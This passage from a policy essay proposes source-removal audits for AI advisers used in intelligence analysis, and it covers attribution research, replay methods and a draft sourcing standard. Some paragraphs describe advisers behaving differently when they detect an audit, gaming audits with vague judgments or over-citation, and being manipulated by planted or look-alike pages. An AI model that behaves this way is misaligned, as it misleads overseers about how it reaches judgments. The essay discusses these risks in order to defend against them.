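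Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also rarely acknowledged a lack of evidence. Across two sets of questions, they answered that they didn't know in about 1 percent of cases after the deletions, and in about 3 percent when the search tool reported finding nothing reliable. A standing instruction to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence raised this to 17 percent.

These figures probably overstate the problem for current intelligence, because no model learned about last week's fuel deliveries in training. But a model may have learned that a particular army never attacks in winter, and it could reach the judgment from that without any of the reports.

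A simple check is to run the adviser with an empty source file. If it still reaches the judgment in 150 of 200 runs, its built-in knowledge is usually enough to produce that judgment. This doesn't prove that the adviser relied on built-in knowledge when it had the sources. In the false-date experiments by Abbas and colleagues, a model that could answer without any passages usually still followed the passages when given them. An empty-file run therefore shows which judgments need a closer look.

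The agency could also rename the air base and the country throughout the file. *MemoReason* (2026) uses a similar method, pairing factual documents with fictitious ones that have the same structure and questions, so a difference in performance is more likely to come from the model's prior knowledge. If the adviser no longer reaches its judgment after the renaming, it was probably using prior knowledge of the real base. But some of that knowledge may be useful, and an analyst would use it too.

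An agency can compare advisers by asking them about recent events. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) contains 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built. Without searching, every model tested got less than 2 percent right, compared with up to 44.5 percent on an older set of search questions.

A more drastic remedy is to train a model that remembers fewer facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) did this by changing how models learn about named people, places and things. The models lost nearly all their ability to recall facts without documents, but answered questions from documents as well as before, and often better. A removal test would be easier to interpret on such a model. However, the model might miss an error in a cable that a model with more knowledge would catch.

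### Can anyone trace the answer to the training data?

If the adviser reaches its judgment with an empty file, the official may want to know which training documents it came from. In principle, someone could remove a document from the training data, train the model again, and see whether the answer changes. That is impractical for a large model, so researchers use *influence functions* to estimate the result:

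influence = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g(answer) and g(document) are gradients, which list how the model's error on each text would change with a small change to each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how the training error curves as the parameters change together. The influence is high when learning from the document would also make the answer more likely. The formula assumes that the model has been trained to a point of minimum error, which large models rarely reach. Researchers also have to approximate H because it is too big to calculate.

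In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by retraining small models. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that stated certain facts, such as sentences that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. The retrained model lost 261 of the facts, so the original model had presumably learned them from the removed sentences. Influence functions should have found these sentences, but on average at most 26 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. With one of the best methods, two thirds mentioned only one half, such as Warsaw without Poland.

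The original model had learned about 660 of the facts its training text covered, and roughly 400 of those survived the removal. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the models only had to choose from a list of possible answers. But a model can also infer a fact from related ones, and then there may be no single document to trace it to.

Results on larger models are not much better. Ruis and colleagues (2025), cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, found that in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, the documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary keyword search was better than influence functions at finding documents that stated a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to redundant and distracting documents. *From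 Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the training data.

Attribution methods can also give conflicting results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method gives the result they want. An agency that uses these methods should therefore choose one before it sees the results.

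Searching the training data for matching text is much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the longest phrases in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those with the most unusual wording and shows the documents that contain them. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, in about four and a half seconds. A user can often open the original web page and judge how reliable it is. But the researchers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or even supports it.

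Exact matching also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than another method on longer pieces of code with changed names. OLMoTrace may be least useful for judgments. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to a model's answers to moral questions, 86 percent of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and about 1 percent was in its decision.

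Both approaches require the training data, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish. For now, an agency can't reliably trace an AI adviser's judgment to a training document. The agency can tell the official that the adviser usually reaches the judgment without any sources, and ask an analyst to find a current source that confirms or contradicts the judgment.

### When removing a document changes the search

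Removal is harder to interpret when the adviser looks for its own sources. Suppose the logistics officer's report names a company that delivers fuel to the army. The adviser searches for the company and finds two cables about its contracts. Without the officer's report, it never learns the name or finds the cables. It may also search for something else and find an article that the original search missed.

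*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An agent found a passage that didn't mention a party but named the governor as Linda Lingle, and the agent needed that name for its next search.

To see how often this happens, the researchers took the documents that a small agent had read in about a thousand searches, deleted them one at a time, and replayed the search from that point. They scored the effect on the final answer, the next search and the number of steps. About 36 percent of the documents did not help a model that read them alone, but the agent did worse overall when one of them was deleted.

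Some of that 36 percent is probably chance. The researchers replayed each deletion only once, and on average, deleting a document very slightly improved the final answer. A search that changes course can end better or worse for reasons that have little to do with the missing document. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) similarly warns that full reruns are hard to interpret because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons.

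Removal can also make sources look more important than they were. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on difficult search questions, counting a question as correct if the model got it right at least once in four attempts. Without a search tool, the models got 26 percent right on average. With a search tool but without the documents that supported the answer, they got 6 percent right. The irrelevant and misleading documents that remained seem to have led the models away from correct answers they could give without searching. An agency that removed the supporting documents could blame their absence for errors that the remaining documents caused.

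The adviser may also look for a replacement. In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) blocked web pages that agents needed for their tasks, for example with a paywall or a dead link. The agent could still complete some tasks by finding a copy of the page or another version of the same work, but it had to say if it used another version. In other tasks, it was supposed to report that the information was unavailable. The average success rate fell from 89 to 44 percent.

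When the agency withholds a report, it should therefore also remove copies and earlier versions of that report. It should do this without telling the adviser, because an error message can change how the adviser works. Chandradevan and colleagues found that Sonnet 5.5 made about twice as many searches on one set of questions when the tool returned a message that it had found nothing reliable. *DeepStress* (2026) found that some agents named particular sources in their searches more often when the documents they received were less trustworthy.

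### Frozen replay or a fresh search?

The agency can avoid some of these problems by saving everything the adviser read and turning off its search tool for the test. There are three main ways to do the rerun:

| Type of rerun | What stays the same | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen replay | All the other documents the adviser read | Whether the draft depends on the text of the withheld document | Keeps documents that the adviser found only because of the withheld one |
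| Replay from one step | Everything before the adviser saw the document | Whether the document changed the later search and the judgment | Later steps can diverge by chance |
| Fresh search | The question and instructions | Whether a new inquiry without the document would reach the judgment | Chance and changes in the available material affect the whole search |

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) used frozen replay to study which web pages GPT-5.4 cites. They saved 129 of its searches and rebuilt each conversation with live search turned off. They then changed one thing, such as the order of two pages, and checked with software that everything else was identical before the model wrote a new answer.

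In the original searches, GPT-5.4 cited 85 percent of pages that first appeared at the top of a list of results and 43 percent of those that first appeared in fifth place. But moving a page above a competing page raised its chance of being cited by only about 8 percentage points in the main experiment, and not at all in a follow-up. Much of the original difference probably arose because search engines put better pages first. Even with identical inputs, 15 percent of the model's decisions about whether to cite a page changed when it answered again, so frozen replay still needs many runs.

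A frozen replay can miss a document's effect on the search. Suppose the adviser reaches its judgment in 180 of 200 runs with the officer's report. In a frozen replay without the report, it does so in 150 runs, because it still has the two cables about the fuel company. If the agency instead reruns the search without the report, starting from the step where it appeared, the adviser reaches the judgment in only 70 runs. The report's effect is 0.15 in the frozen replay and 0.55 when the search is rerun. An official who wants to know how much the judgment would weaken if the officer proved to be a liar needs the larger figure.

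The agency also has to delete any of the adviser's own notes that repeat the report. Otherwise, a note saying "depots hold three days of fuel" would keep the report's main point in the file. The agency can avoid this by replaying from the step where the report appeared, because the adviser then has to write its later notes again.

For an adviser that searches, the best default is probably to replay from that step and also run a frozen replay to show how much of the effect came from the document's text. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) points out that the saved copy has to reproduce the search environment exactly. This should be easier with an agency's own database than with the live web. A fresh search is more useful after a recall, when the agency wants to know what it would conclude today.

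### Evidence that the adviser ignored

Removing a source has no effect if the source is irrelevant, or if the adviser should have used it but didn't. Suppose the adviser overlooks the cable reporting that the army has rented civilian tanker trucks. Withholding the cable changes the advice no more than withholding an article on gasoline prices, even though the cable casts doubt on the assumption that the army can't move until it refills its depots.

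AI agents often neglect useful evidence. In *LiveBrowseComp*, four models used a document that supported the right answer in 25 to 32 percent of the cases where they had found one, although the count missed any use more than three rounds later. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) had agents look for papers that could inspire new research. About half of the relevant papers didn't appear in any of an agent's searches, and the agents left many of the papers they did find out of their top rankings. Removal can't reveal the importance of a document that the adviser never found, because there is nothing to withhold.

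COVERAGE-TRACE, the fact-replacement method by Karkehabadi and colleagues, can help find evidence that a draft left out, because it starts from a fact in the source instead of from the draft. It compares how likely the same summary is before and after the change to the fact:

change = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log probability that the model gives the summary's tokens. In one example, the researchers took a source that said nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well and changed the figure to two thirds, one half or one third. This changed ℓ more for a summary that said "nearly three quarters" than for one that said "a large share." A small change in ℓ suggests that the summary left the fact out.

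The method detected omissions better than methods that only compared the texts. On one model its AUROC was 0.825, against 0.640 for the best of them. With a single replacement, it did best on quantities, at 0.888, and scored lower on qualifications (0.766) and the reasons for decisions (0.719), both of which often matter more in an intelligence report. A dropped condition like "only after repairs" in the attaché's cable would be a qualification. The figures for each type come from only 20 to 24 examples. The method's sensitivity to wording could also mislead a reviewer. In one case, changing "simple" to "complex" gave the correct result, but changing it to "straightforward," which means almost the same thing, reversed the result.

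COVERAGE-TRACE also requires access to the model's word probabilities, and it does not identify which facts the agency should test. An analyst could list the facts that should matter before reading the draft, since the draft may draw attention to the facts it mentions. The agency could then exaggerate one of them and rerun the adviser. If the cable says that the army has rented 20 tanker trucks, the agency could change the number to 600. If the judgment stays the same, the adviser may be ignoring the cable or discounting it for a good reason. Either way, an analyst should read the cable before the official relies on the judgment.

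### Evidence that is out of date

An adviser can also give weight to information that a later report has replaced. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied this in eight open models, using conversations in which people asked for things such as restaurants and hotels and sometimes changed their minds. In one test, both conversations in each pair contained the same two values, and only a final cue showed which one applied. Models chose the correct value in both conversations for between 3 percent of pairs (a small Qwen model) and 72 percent (a 70-billion-parameter Llama model).

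The researchers also blocked the models from using the original statement and measured how much their preference for its value fell. On a logarithmic scale, it fell by 14.7 on average when the statement was still current and by 6.3 when a later one had replaced it. Some fall is natural, because the blocked statement was the only place where the value appeared. But four turns after a change, the old statement still had more influence than the new one in half of the models. The larger and newer models that an agency would use may do better, and intelligence reports are very different from restaurant bookings.

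Suppose the logistics officer reports on January 4 that the depots hold three days of fuel, then corrects the figure to thirty days on January 20. The adviser reads both reports. A removal test shows that the adviser's judgment depends on the January 4 report, and the official is reassured because the source is well placed, even though the officer has retracted that report.

The test is useful here if the agency knows what result to expect. Withholding a report that its source has retracted should not change the adviser's answer, so any clear change is a warning. This doesn't apply to every old report, because an accurate figure from last month can help show a trend. An agency that recalls a report should also delete it from the adviser's files instead of relying on the recall notice to cancel its effect.

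### When a decisive source is a bad one

The size of the effect of removing a source doesn't show whether a judgment should depend on that source so much. A judgment might rightly depend on one intercepted order from the army's commander, or wrongly on a forged order that someone put online, and removing either could have an effect of 0.9. A judgment that depends on one source isn't necessarily weak either, because ten poor sources are not always better than one excellent one.

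A source's influence can depend on things unrelated to its quality. Selvam and Ghosh had a model rewrite web pages either as plain paragraphs or with headings, lists and tables, keeping the facts the same. GPT-5.4 cited the structured version about 0.5 more times per answer than the plain version, which averaged 2.7 citations. It was unclear whether the structure made GPT-5.4 more likely to cite a page at all, and a citation doesn't prove that the answer depended on the page. But the pages weren't designed to deceive, and a hostile author could try much harder. Selvam and Ghosh cite earlier work showing that edits to a page can make AI search tools feature it more prominently (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) and that page content can manipulate their rankings (Pfrommer and colleagues, 2024).

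AI agents are also vulnerable to pages that only resemble the right source. Liu, Sun and colleagues placed pages with similar titles and topics where agents would find them after their original page was blocked, and the agents often used these look-alikes. An adversary could put a false version of a well-known report where an AI adviser is likely to look when the real one is behind a paywall.

The removal test can help find a planted source, as *ContextCite* did with planted instructions, because it points to whatever changed the answer. But an adversary who knew about the test could put the same claim on several sites, so the agency should withhold all the pages making that claim at once, and have someone check the provenance of every decisive source or group. If the adversary planted the claim in the model's training data instead, withholding sources would not reveal it. *From Reweighting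 to Rewriting* describes an attempt to change models' behavior by altering selected training examples, but the method worked reliably only on image models.

### Advisers that notice the test

An AI adviser that detects an audit may read more carefully or follow its sourcing instructions more strictly than it does in ordinary use. The test would then show how it behaves during audits, which may differ from how it wrote the official's brief.

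There is little direct evidence on how this affects source removal tests. When Abbas and colleagues altered dates, their largest model sometimes objected to the false date, but the smaller ones hardly ever did. A model could object without suspecting a test, since a date can be wrong for many reasons. Still, stronger models will probably notice more of the changes that testers make.

Withholding a report is harder to notice than altering it, if nothing else in the file refers to it. A cable that begins "further to the logistics officer's report of January 4" would show the adviser that a report is missing.

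An agency should therefore run some checks without warning, on recent questions and real files, through the same software that analysts use. The staff or company responsible for the adviser shouldn't know in advance which questions the agency will choose. The agency could also repeat some checks with a clear statement that they are part of an audit. If the adviser depends on different sources when that statement is included, the agency shouldn't treat announced audits as evidence of how the adviser works the rest of the time.

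## What would an auditable sourcing standard for AI advisers require?

A sourcing standard for AI advisers is auditable if someone other than the adviser can check whether a brief meets it. A rule requiring an adviser to name its most important sources isn't auditable by itself, because a reviewer has nothing to compare the named sources with. Rerunning the adviser without those sources would provide a comparison, though reruns have limits. Current and former intelligence officers have published several proposals for updating the rules, and one proposal comes close to requiring reruns.

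### Proposals for updating the standards

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) examines what an AI tool would have to do for analysts to use it and still meet ICD 203. McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, looked at two of the nine tradecraft standards, which require analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgments and to analyze alternatives.

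The tool would have to cite its source documents so that an analyst could read the originals and recreate the findings. It should put exact wording in quotation marks and report facts before it characterizes them. Suppose a surveillance team follows a suspected spy who drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and pulls over. The tool should report those details, not just that the suspect drove "evasively." It may add that this could be an attempt to evade surveillance, if it cites a source on what such attempts look like. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should change its findings.

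McMahon also wants the tool to identify the assumptions its argument depends on, and adds in a footnote that if a tool can identify how a judgment would hold up without key information, its user can see which parts of the analysis are critical. This is nearly a source removal test, except that the tool would be reporting on itself. Most of the frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested did this kind of self-reporting badly, so an agency would have to check the tool's account with reruns. McMahon's replicable citations have a similar gap, because they show that a source supports a judgment but not whether the judgment depends on it.

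McMahon would keep the human analyst responsible for the result. The proposed addition to ICD 203 says that analysts who use generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. ICD 505 later included a similar rule on accountability. However, McMahon expects it may become harder to separate what a tool suggested from what the analyst thinks, and cites research in which workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own. An analyst may also receive a finding from someone else without knowing that AI produced it.

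Later proposals disagree about how much of the existing system to keep. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, proposes keeping the tradecraft standards but extending them to the data an AI tool received, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing a model. It recommends building these requirements into the tools. It also warns that tradecraft can become a bureaucratic performance, and criticizes the rules for formatting endnotes as almost as detailed as *The Chicago Manual of Style*.

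The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes much further and proposes replacing the finished report with a searchable log of the whole analysis. Each item in the log would carry its source, the system action that found it, and every decision an analyst made about it. The log would also keep each judgment as the analyst first made it, so the team could later score it against what happened. The proposal comes from people who are building an intelligence team around AI, and they acknowledge that they don't yet have a long track record to show that it works.

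*After the Intelligence Cycle* would leave judgments to people because a model's account of its reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. McMahon also keeps people in charge, but mainly so that someone is accountable. The difference matters if the CIA's AI coworkers draft key judgments. Under McMahon's wording, an analyst could adopt such a draft after thinking it through, if they could defend it. *After the Intelligence Cycle* would have the analyst form the judgment and the system only record it.

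Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, doubts that human and AI work can be separated so neatly. Pfaff describes generative AI as a co-author that affects how analysts frame a problem before they reach a conclusion. Pfaff still recommends marking AI contributions separately from human ones, along with audit logs, validation steps and reviews of cases where an AI-derived judgment led to a mistake. Marking the sentences an AI tool wrote would miss its influence on the question the analyst decided to ask. An agency could trace some of that influence by saving the analyst's earlier exchanges with the tool.

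The proposals also differ on speed. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warns that without changes to policy and investment, the US agencies could become obsolete before they notice. Edmondson, in *Judgment Under Tempo*, worries that systems rewarding speed and easily readable products can gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or hold back when they are unsure, and that this rarely shows up as an immediate error. Both articles appeared in the CIA's journal.

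The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* says that an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies, source validation or approval. It recommends that agencies redesign their standards for sourcing and confidence without abandoning them. It also reports that, according to Ellis, CIA analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights. None of these proposals specifies a pass-or-fail test for AI advisers.

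### A candidate standard

The table below is an original synthesis of ICD 206, these proposals and the source removal test. It is not an official standard, and nobody has tried it out.

| Requirement | Output required | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation where a judgment depends on a source | An endnote for every source that the text cites or the judgment depends on | Withhold all the sources that the brief doesn't mention | The judgment changes |
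| Background listed apart | A separate list with a reason for each item | Withhold the whole list | The judgment changes, or an item has no reason |
| Descriptors carried over from the original | The original report's description of its source, with any changes marked and explained | Compare the two descriptions | An unmarked change in meaning, or a description with no basis in the original |
| Decisive sources named | A source summary statement that names the sources, or groups of sources, on which the judgment depends | Withhold each source, then each group that makes the same point | The statement omits a decisive source or group, or names one that makes no clear difference |
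| Built-in knowledge labeled | A warning if the adviser usually reaches the judgment without sources, and a label on each fact that has none | Run the adviser with an empty file, and trace each fact to a document | The warning or a label is missing |
| Material kept for replay | The documents, prompts, notes, settings and model version, and the draft before anyone edited it | Run the adviser again with nothing withheld | The agency can't do so, or most reruns don't reach the judgment |

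The first three requirements adapt what human analysts are already required or allowed to do. The fourth makes mandatory what ICD 206 only encourages. The fifth has no counterpart for people, and the sixth calls for more than keeping a copy of the adviser's answer.

Before an important brief goes out, the agency's software, rather than the AI adviser, could identify the decisive sources by running the removal test and put the results in the source summary statement. For a routine brief, the agency could accept the adviser's own attribution and check a sample later. The auditor tests the statement whether the adviser or the software produced it.

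The standard also has to allow for sources that support a judgment without being decisive. An endnote could mark these as "supporting," so that readers could still open them. For the runway, a brief that met the standard might read:

> The runway can take heavy bombers. A defense attaché recently reported the same in a cable (endnote 1, supporting). The AI adviser gives the same answer without the cable or any other source, so the answer may rest on old information from its training. We have not found a recent inspection of the runway.

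This warning gives the official a reason to ask for a satellite image.

The agency must decide in advance what counts as a changed judgment. It could count a judgment as changed if the share of runs that reach it falls by at least 30 percentage points. If auditors chose the threshold after seeing the results, they could pass or fail almost any adviser they liked.

### Putting the results in machine-readable citations

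US agencies already have a data format that could carry this information. ODNI's *Source Citations* describes SRC.XML, a specification for encoding the citations in analytic products so that software can read them. The latest public version dates from May 2022. One purpose of the specification is to make it easier to trace collected information to the judgments analysts draw from it. Another is to let collectors analyze how and how often analysts use their information, so that agencies can manage collection better.

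An AI adviser could distort those counts. If it regularly reaches an answer first and then cites a cable that supports it, the attaché who wrote the cable will seem more useful than they are. The agency might then spend money on reporting that doesn't change its judgments and cut a source whose reports do change them.

Agencies could reduce this problem by adding a few fields to each citation that record whether the source is decisive, supporting or background; which other sources can replace it; how often the adviser reached the judgment with and without it; and when this was tested. If an agency later withdrew the logistics officer's report, software could also use these fields to list first the judgments for which the report had been decisive, then the others that cited it.

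### How much would an audit cost?

Suppose a judgment draws on 12 sources. An auditor withholds them one at a time, with 20 reruns for each, and does 20 runs with nothing withheld:

12 × 20 + 20 = 260 runs

An empty-file test adds another 20 runs, and so does each group of sources. If the adviser takes half an hour to answer, the first 260 runs alone need 130 hours of computing. An agency that did this for a thousand judgments a year would need 260,000 runs, so it will probably have to audit a random sample.

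Testing groups of sources first can reduce the number of runs. If the auditor divides the 12 sources into four groups of three, the first round takes 100 runs. If only one group matters, testing its three members takes 60 more, for a total of 160. Each group should contain sources that make the same point, as in any removal test.

Twenty reruns are enough to find only large effects. With a threshold of 30 percentage points, they would detect a true fall from 90 to 50 percent about four times in five, but a fall from 90 to 70 percent only about a quarter of the time.

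The size of the sample depends on what the agency wants to be able to say. Suppose auditors choose 59 judgments at random and all of them pass. If the true failure rate were 5 percent, the chance of this would be:

(1 − 0.05)^59 ≈ 0.048

The agency can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent. At 260 runs each, the audit takes 15,340 runs, or 7,670 hours of computing, which is a little over three days if the agency can do 100 runs at once. That seems feasible for an agency that relies on an AI adviser every day, but reviewers would also need time to check descriptors, group the sources and read the drafts.

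A rule that allows no failures would often reject good advisers. An adviser with a true failure rate of 1 percent would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one failure in the sample of 59. Allowing one failure requires a sample of 93 for the same confidence, but it raises that adviser's chance of passing from about 55 percent to about 76 percent.

Some failures will be false alarms. If an adviser reaches each judgment in 90 percent of runs and no source makes any difference, one or two apparent effects will still meet the 30-point threshold by chance across 59 judgments with 12 sources each. Auditors should retest each apparent effect with perhaps 100 new runs per condition.

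The result applies only to the set of judgments the auditors sampled from. If the company updates the model, or the agency starts using it for a new region, the old audit may no longer apply. To show a failure rate below 5 percent in each of five subject areas, the agency would need 59 passes per area, or 295 altogether. To show a rate below 1 percent overall, it would need 299 passes.

Even after a successful audit, a thousand judgments could include several dozen failures, and the official wouldn't know which ones they were. The agency should therefore individually test the most consequential judgments, such as one that might lead to moving troops. It should count these judgments in its estimate of the overall failure rate only if the random sample also selected them.

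### Who would do the audits?

Reviewers inside the agency have the clearances, the files and some knowledge of the subject, so they are the obvious people to run most of the tests. ICD 505 already leaves each agency to audit its own AI. But an agency that has spent heavily on an AI adviser may be reluctant to find that it fails.

The company that built the adviser could run the tests most easily and might be able to use the model's internals. But it has an even stronger interest in a good result, and it usually shouldn't see the agency's classified reports. University researchers have less to gain, but without clearances they can test only the commercial version on public documents. Their results could still be valuable, since an adviser that misidentifies which news articles were decisive will probably do the same with cables.

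An inspector from outside the agency's analytic offices could choose the sample, set the thresholds and repeat some of the tests. An inspector general could do this, or the ODNI staff who review finished intelligence could, because the law bars those staff from helping to produce it. The Director of National Intelligence could probably assign the job without a new law.

The CIA's February 2026 decision to retract or revise 19 products is a warning about how much the choice of inspector matters. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which is outside the intelligence agencies, picked out the products. *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Trump had named new board members in February 2025, including former Republican congressman Devin Nunes and Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. Ellis then led an internal review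 that reached the same conclusion as the board.

Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 Biased Reports After Probe* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that the board had looked at about 300 analyses. The CIA retracted 17 of them and revised two, about 6 percent in total. It also removed some from its database or updated them. Readers would need to know how the board chose the 300 before treating that 6 percent as a failure rate for the agency's work.

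The CIA didn't explain in its statement which standards each product had failed. The three released products came from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations, as Lyngaas noted, so the agency did not single out one president's term. A senior administration official told The New York Times that most of the other products dealt with diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Stimson (2026), in *CIA retracts, revises 19 past intelligence assessments deemed politically biased*. The Times also spoke to former officials who thought the three reports just reflected the priorities of the administrations at the time.

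Senators split along party lines. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had been sending back reports like these for years because they contained no intelligence. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that intelligence professionals, not a politically appointed board, should judge analytic standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026).

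The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* is by Brian O'Neill, a retired senior CIA officer who used to review the President's Daily Brief. O'Neill read the three released reports and found clear judgments, cited reporting and no policy advice. O'Neill accepts that reviewing past analysis is a normal part of the profession, but argues that this review will teach analysts which conclusions bring punishment.

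The CIA has a legitimate interest in correcting bad analysis, and the public can't judge the 16 products it didn't release. But because the agency published neither its criteria nor its reasons for each product, even a fair decision would have been hard to defend.

Publishing reasons doesn't always end such a dispute. In 2025, Ratcliffe released a CIA review of how the agencies had reached their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. It found that the timeline was compressed, access to information was uneven and agency heads were too involved. Ratcliffe treated the review as evidence of manipulation, while O'Neill points out that it affirmed strong tradecraft and did not reject the finding that Russia had interfered.

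A source removal test would avoid some of these arguments. If auditors fix the threshold in advance and choose judgments at random, a Republican auditor and a Democratic one should get similar results. But the test wouldn't have resolved the dispute over the three reports, one of which concluded that Middle Eastern governments' treatment of LGBT people was hindering US initiatives. Reruns could show which reports an AI adviser needed to reach that judgment, but not whether the CIA should have written about the subject or whether it did so to please someone.

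Political pressure could also affect an AI adviser through the people who write its instructions. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that intelligence officers are learning to stay silent from firings and lost security clearances. Jim Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, plans to investigate whether analysts have censored themselves, according to *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Himes said that a legally required survey showed staff beginning to feel "very real political pressure" in 2025.

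A manager could instruct an AI adviser to avoid judgments that contradict the White House. Auditors wouldn't detect this by withholding sources, because the instruction stays the same in every run. They should therefore read the saved instructions and rerun the adviser without any that look suspicious.

### Objections and replies

Delay is the most practical objection, since an ambassador with 30 minutes before a meeting can't wait for 260 reruns. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Ratcliffe says of new technology, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive." The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* argues that agencies are limited less by what they can collect than by what they can interpret and act on in time.

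Most of the standard wouldn't slow the ambassador down. Software can save the documents and prompts, and it can check endnotes and copy source descriptors in seconds. It can also do the 20 empty-file runs at the same time as the draft. The full removal test can come later, as complete sourcing already can in a crisis under ICD 206. But the ambassador may have acted by then, so the brief should at least include a note that nobody has tested which sources it depends on.

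Secrecy is a harder problem. A table showing which reports change the agency's judgments is also a list of its most valuable sources. An enemy who obtained a year of these tables could work out which human sources to hunt for, and software that linked the tables to every brief would make them easier to steal. A log that readers can search may suit the manufacturers and fund managers that *After the Intelligence Cycle* addresses, but an intelligence agency can't open its log to every reader.

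The agency could keep the full results in a restricted annex and give the official a sentence such as "this judgment depends mainly on one sensitive human source." That is less useful than a full description, but the official can still ask for a second source. The auditors would need access to the underlying reports, which limits how many auditors there can be. For a few extremely sensitive sources, the agency might reasonably exempt a judgment from routine audits if an inspector reviews the exemptions.

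A company could also tune its adviser to pass the audit. If auditors penalized only missing sources, the adviser could name every source as decisive, so the fourth requirement also counts named sources that make no difference. A subtler method is to make judgments so vague that withholding a report doesn't change them, such as always saying an attack "cannot be ruled out."

Requiring ICD 203's probability terms makes this more difficult, and scoring the judgments later helps too. *After the Intelligence Cycle* suggests the Brier score, which for a single forecast is:

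Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If an adviser gives an attack a 20 percent chance and none occurs, its score is 0.04. An adviser that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. Scoring takes a long time because the agency has to wait for the outcomes of many events. Meanwhile, the agency should keep its audit questions secret and change them often. Training an adviser to predict the results of reruns is legitimate if it learns to name decisive sources on new questions.

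An official who sees "audited" on a brief may stop checking it, much as readers trusted answers with invented links. But a pass means only that the agency has probably identified the sources that affected the judgment. Those sources could all be wrong, and the test can miss things. The agency could reduce the risk of false assurance by omitting a general seal of approval and reporting the result in the source summary statement, where a warning such as "depends mainly on one unvalidated defector" is more likely to worry readers than reassure them.

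The last objection is that the standard is stricter for machines than for people. Nobody makes an analyst write the same assessment 20 times with one of the reports left out, and analysts may not know what changed their minds either. If the requirements for AI advisers are too strict, analysts may go back to slower methods that are no better sourced, or officials may turn to commercial services that follow no standard. The Cipher Brief's opinion article warns that decision makers could bypass the intelligence agencies.

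Standards for AI advisers should differ somewhat from those for human analysts. An AI adviser can start again without a particular report, but an analyst can't forget it. The same adviser may write thousands of briefs, so one bad habit can affect far more judgments than one analyst's would. Analysts can also lose their jobs over a dishonest report. These reasons apply mainly to AI that drafts or shapes judgments, so a tool that only translates cables or corrects spelling could have lighter rules.

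The agency could also compare analysts with the AI adviser. It could give two groups of analysts the same file, but leave the logistics officer's report out of one group's copy, and ask the other group which sources their judgment depended on. This would be expensive with 20 analysts in each group, but the agency would need to do it for only a few questions. If the analysts were no better than the AI adviser at naming decisive sources, the agency should probably start checking their source summary statements in the same way.
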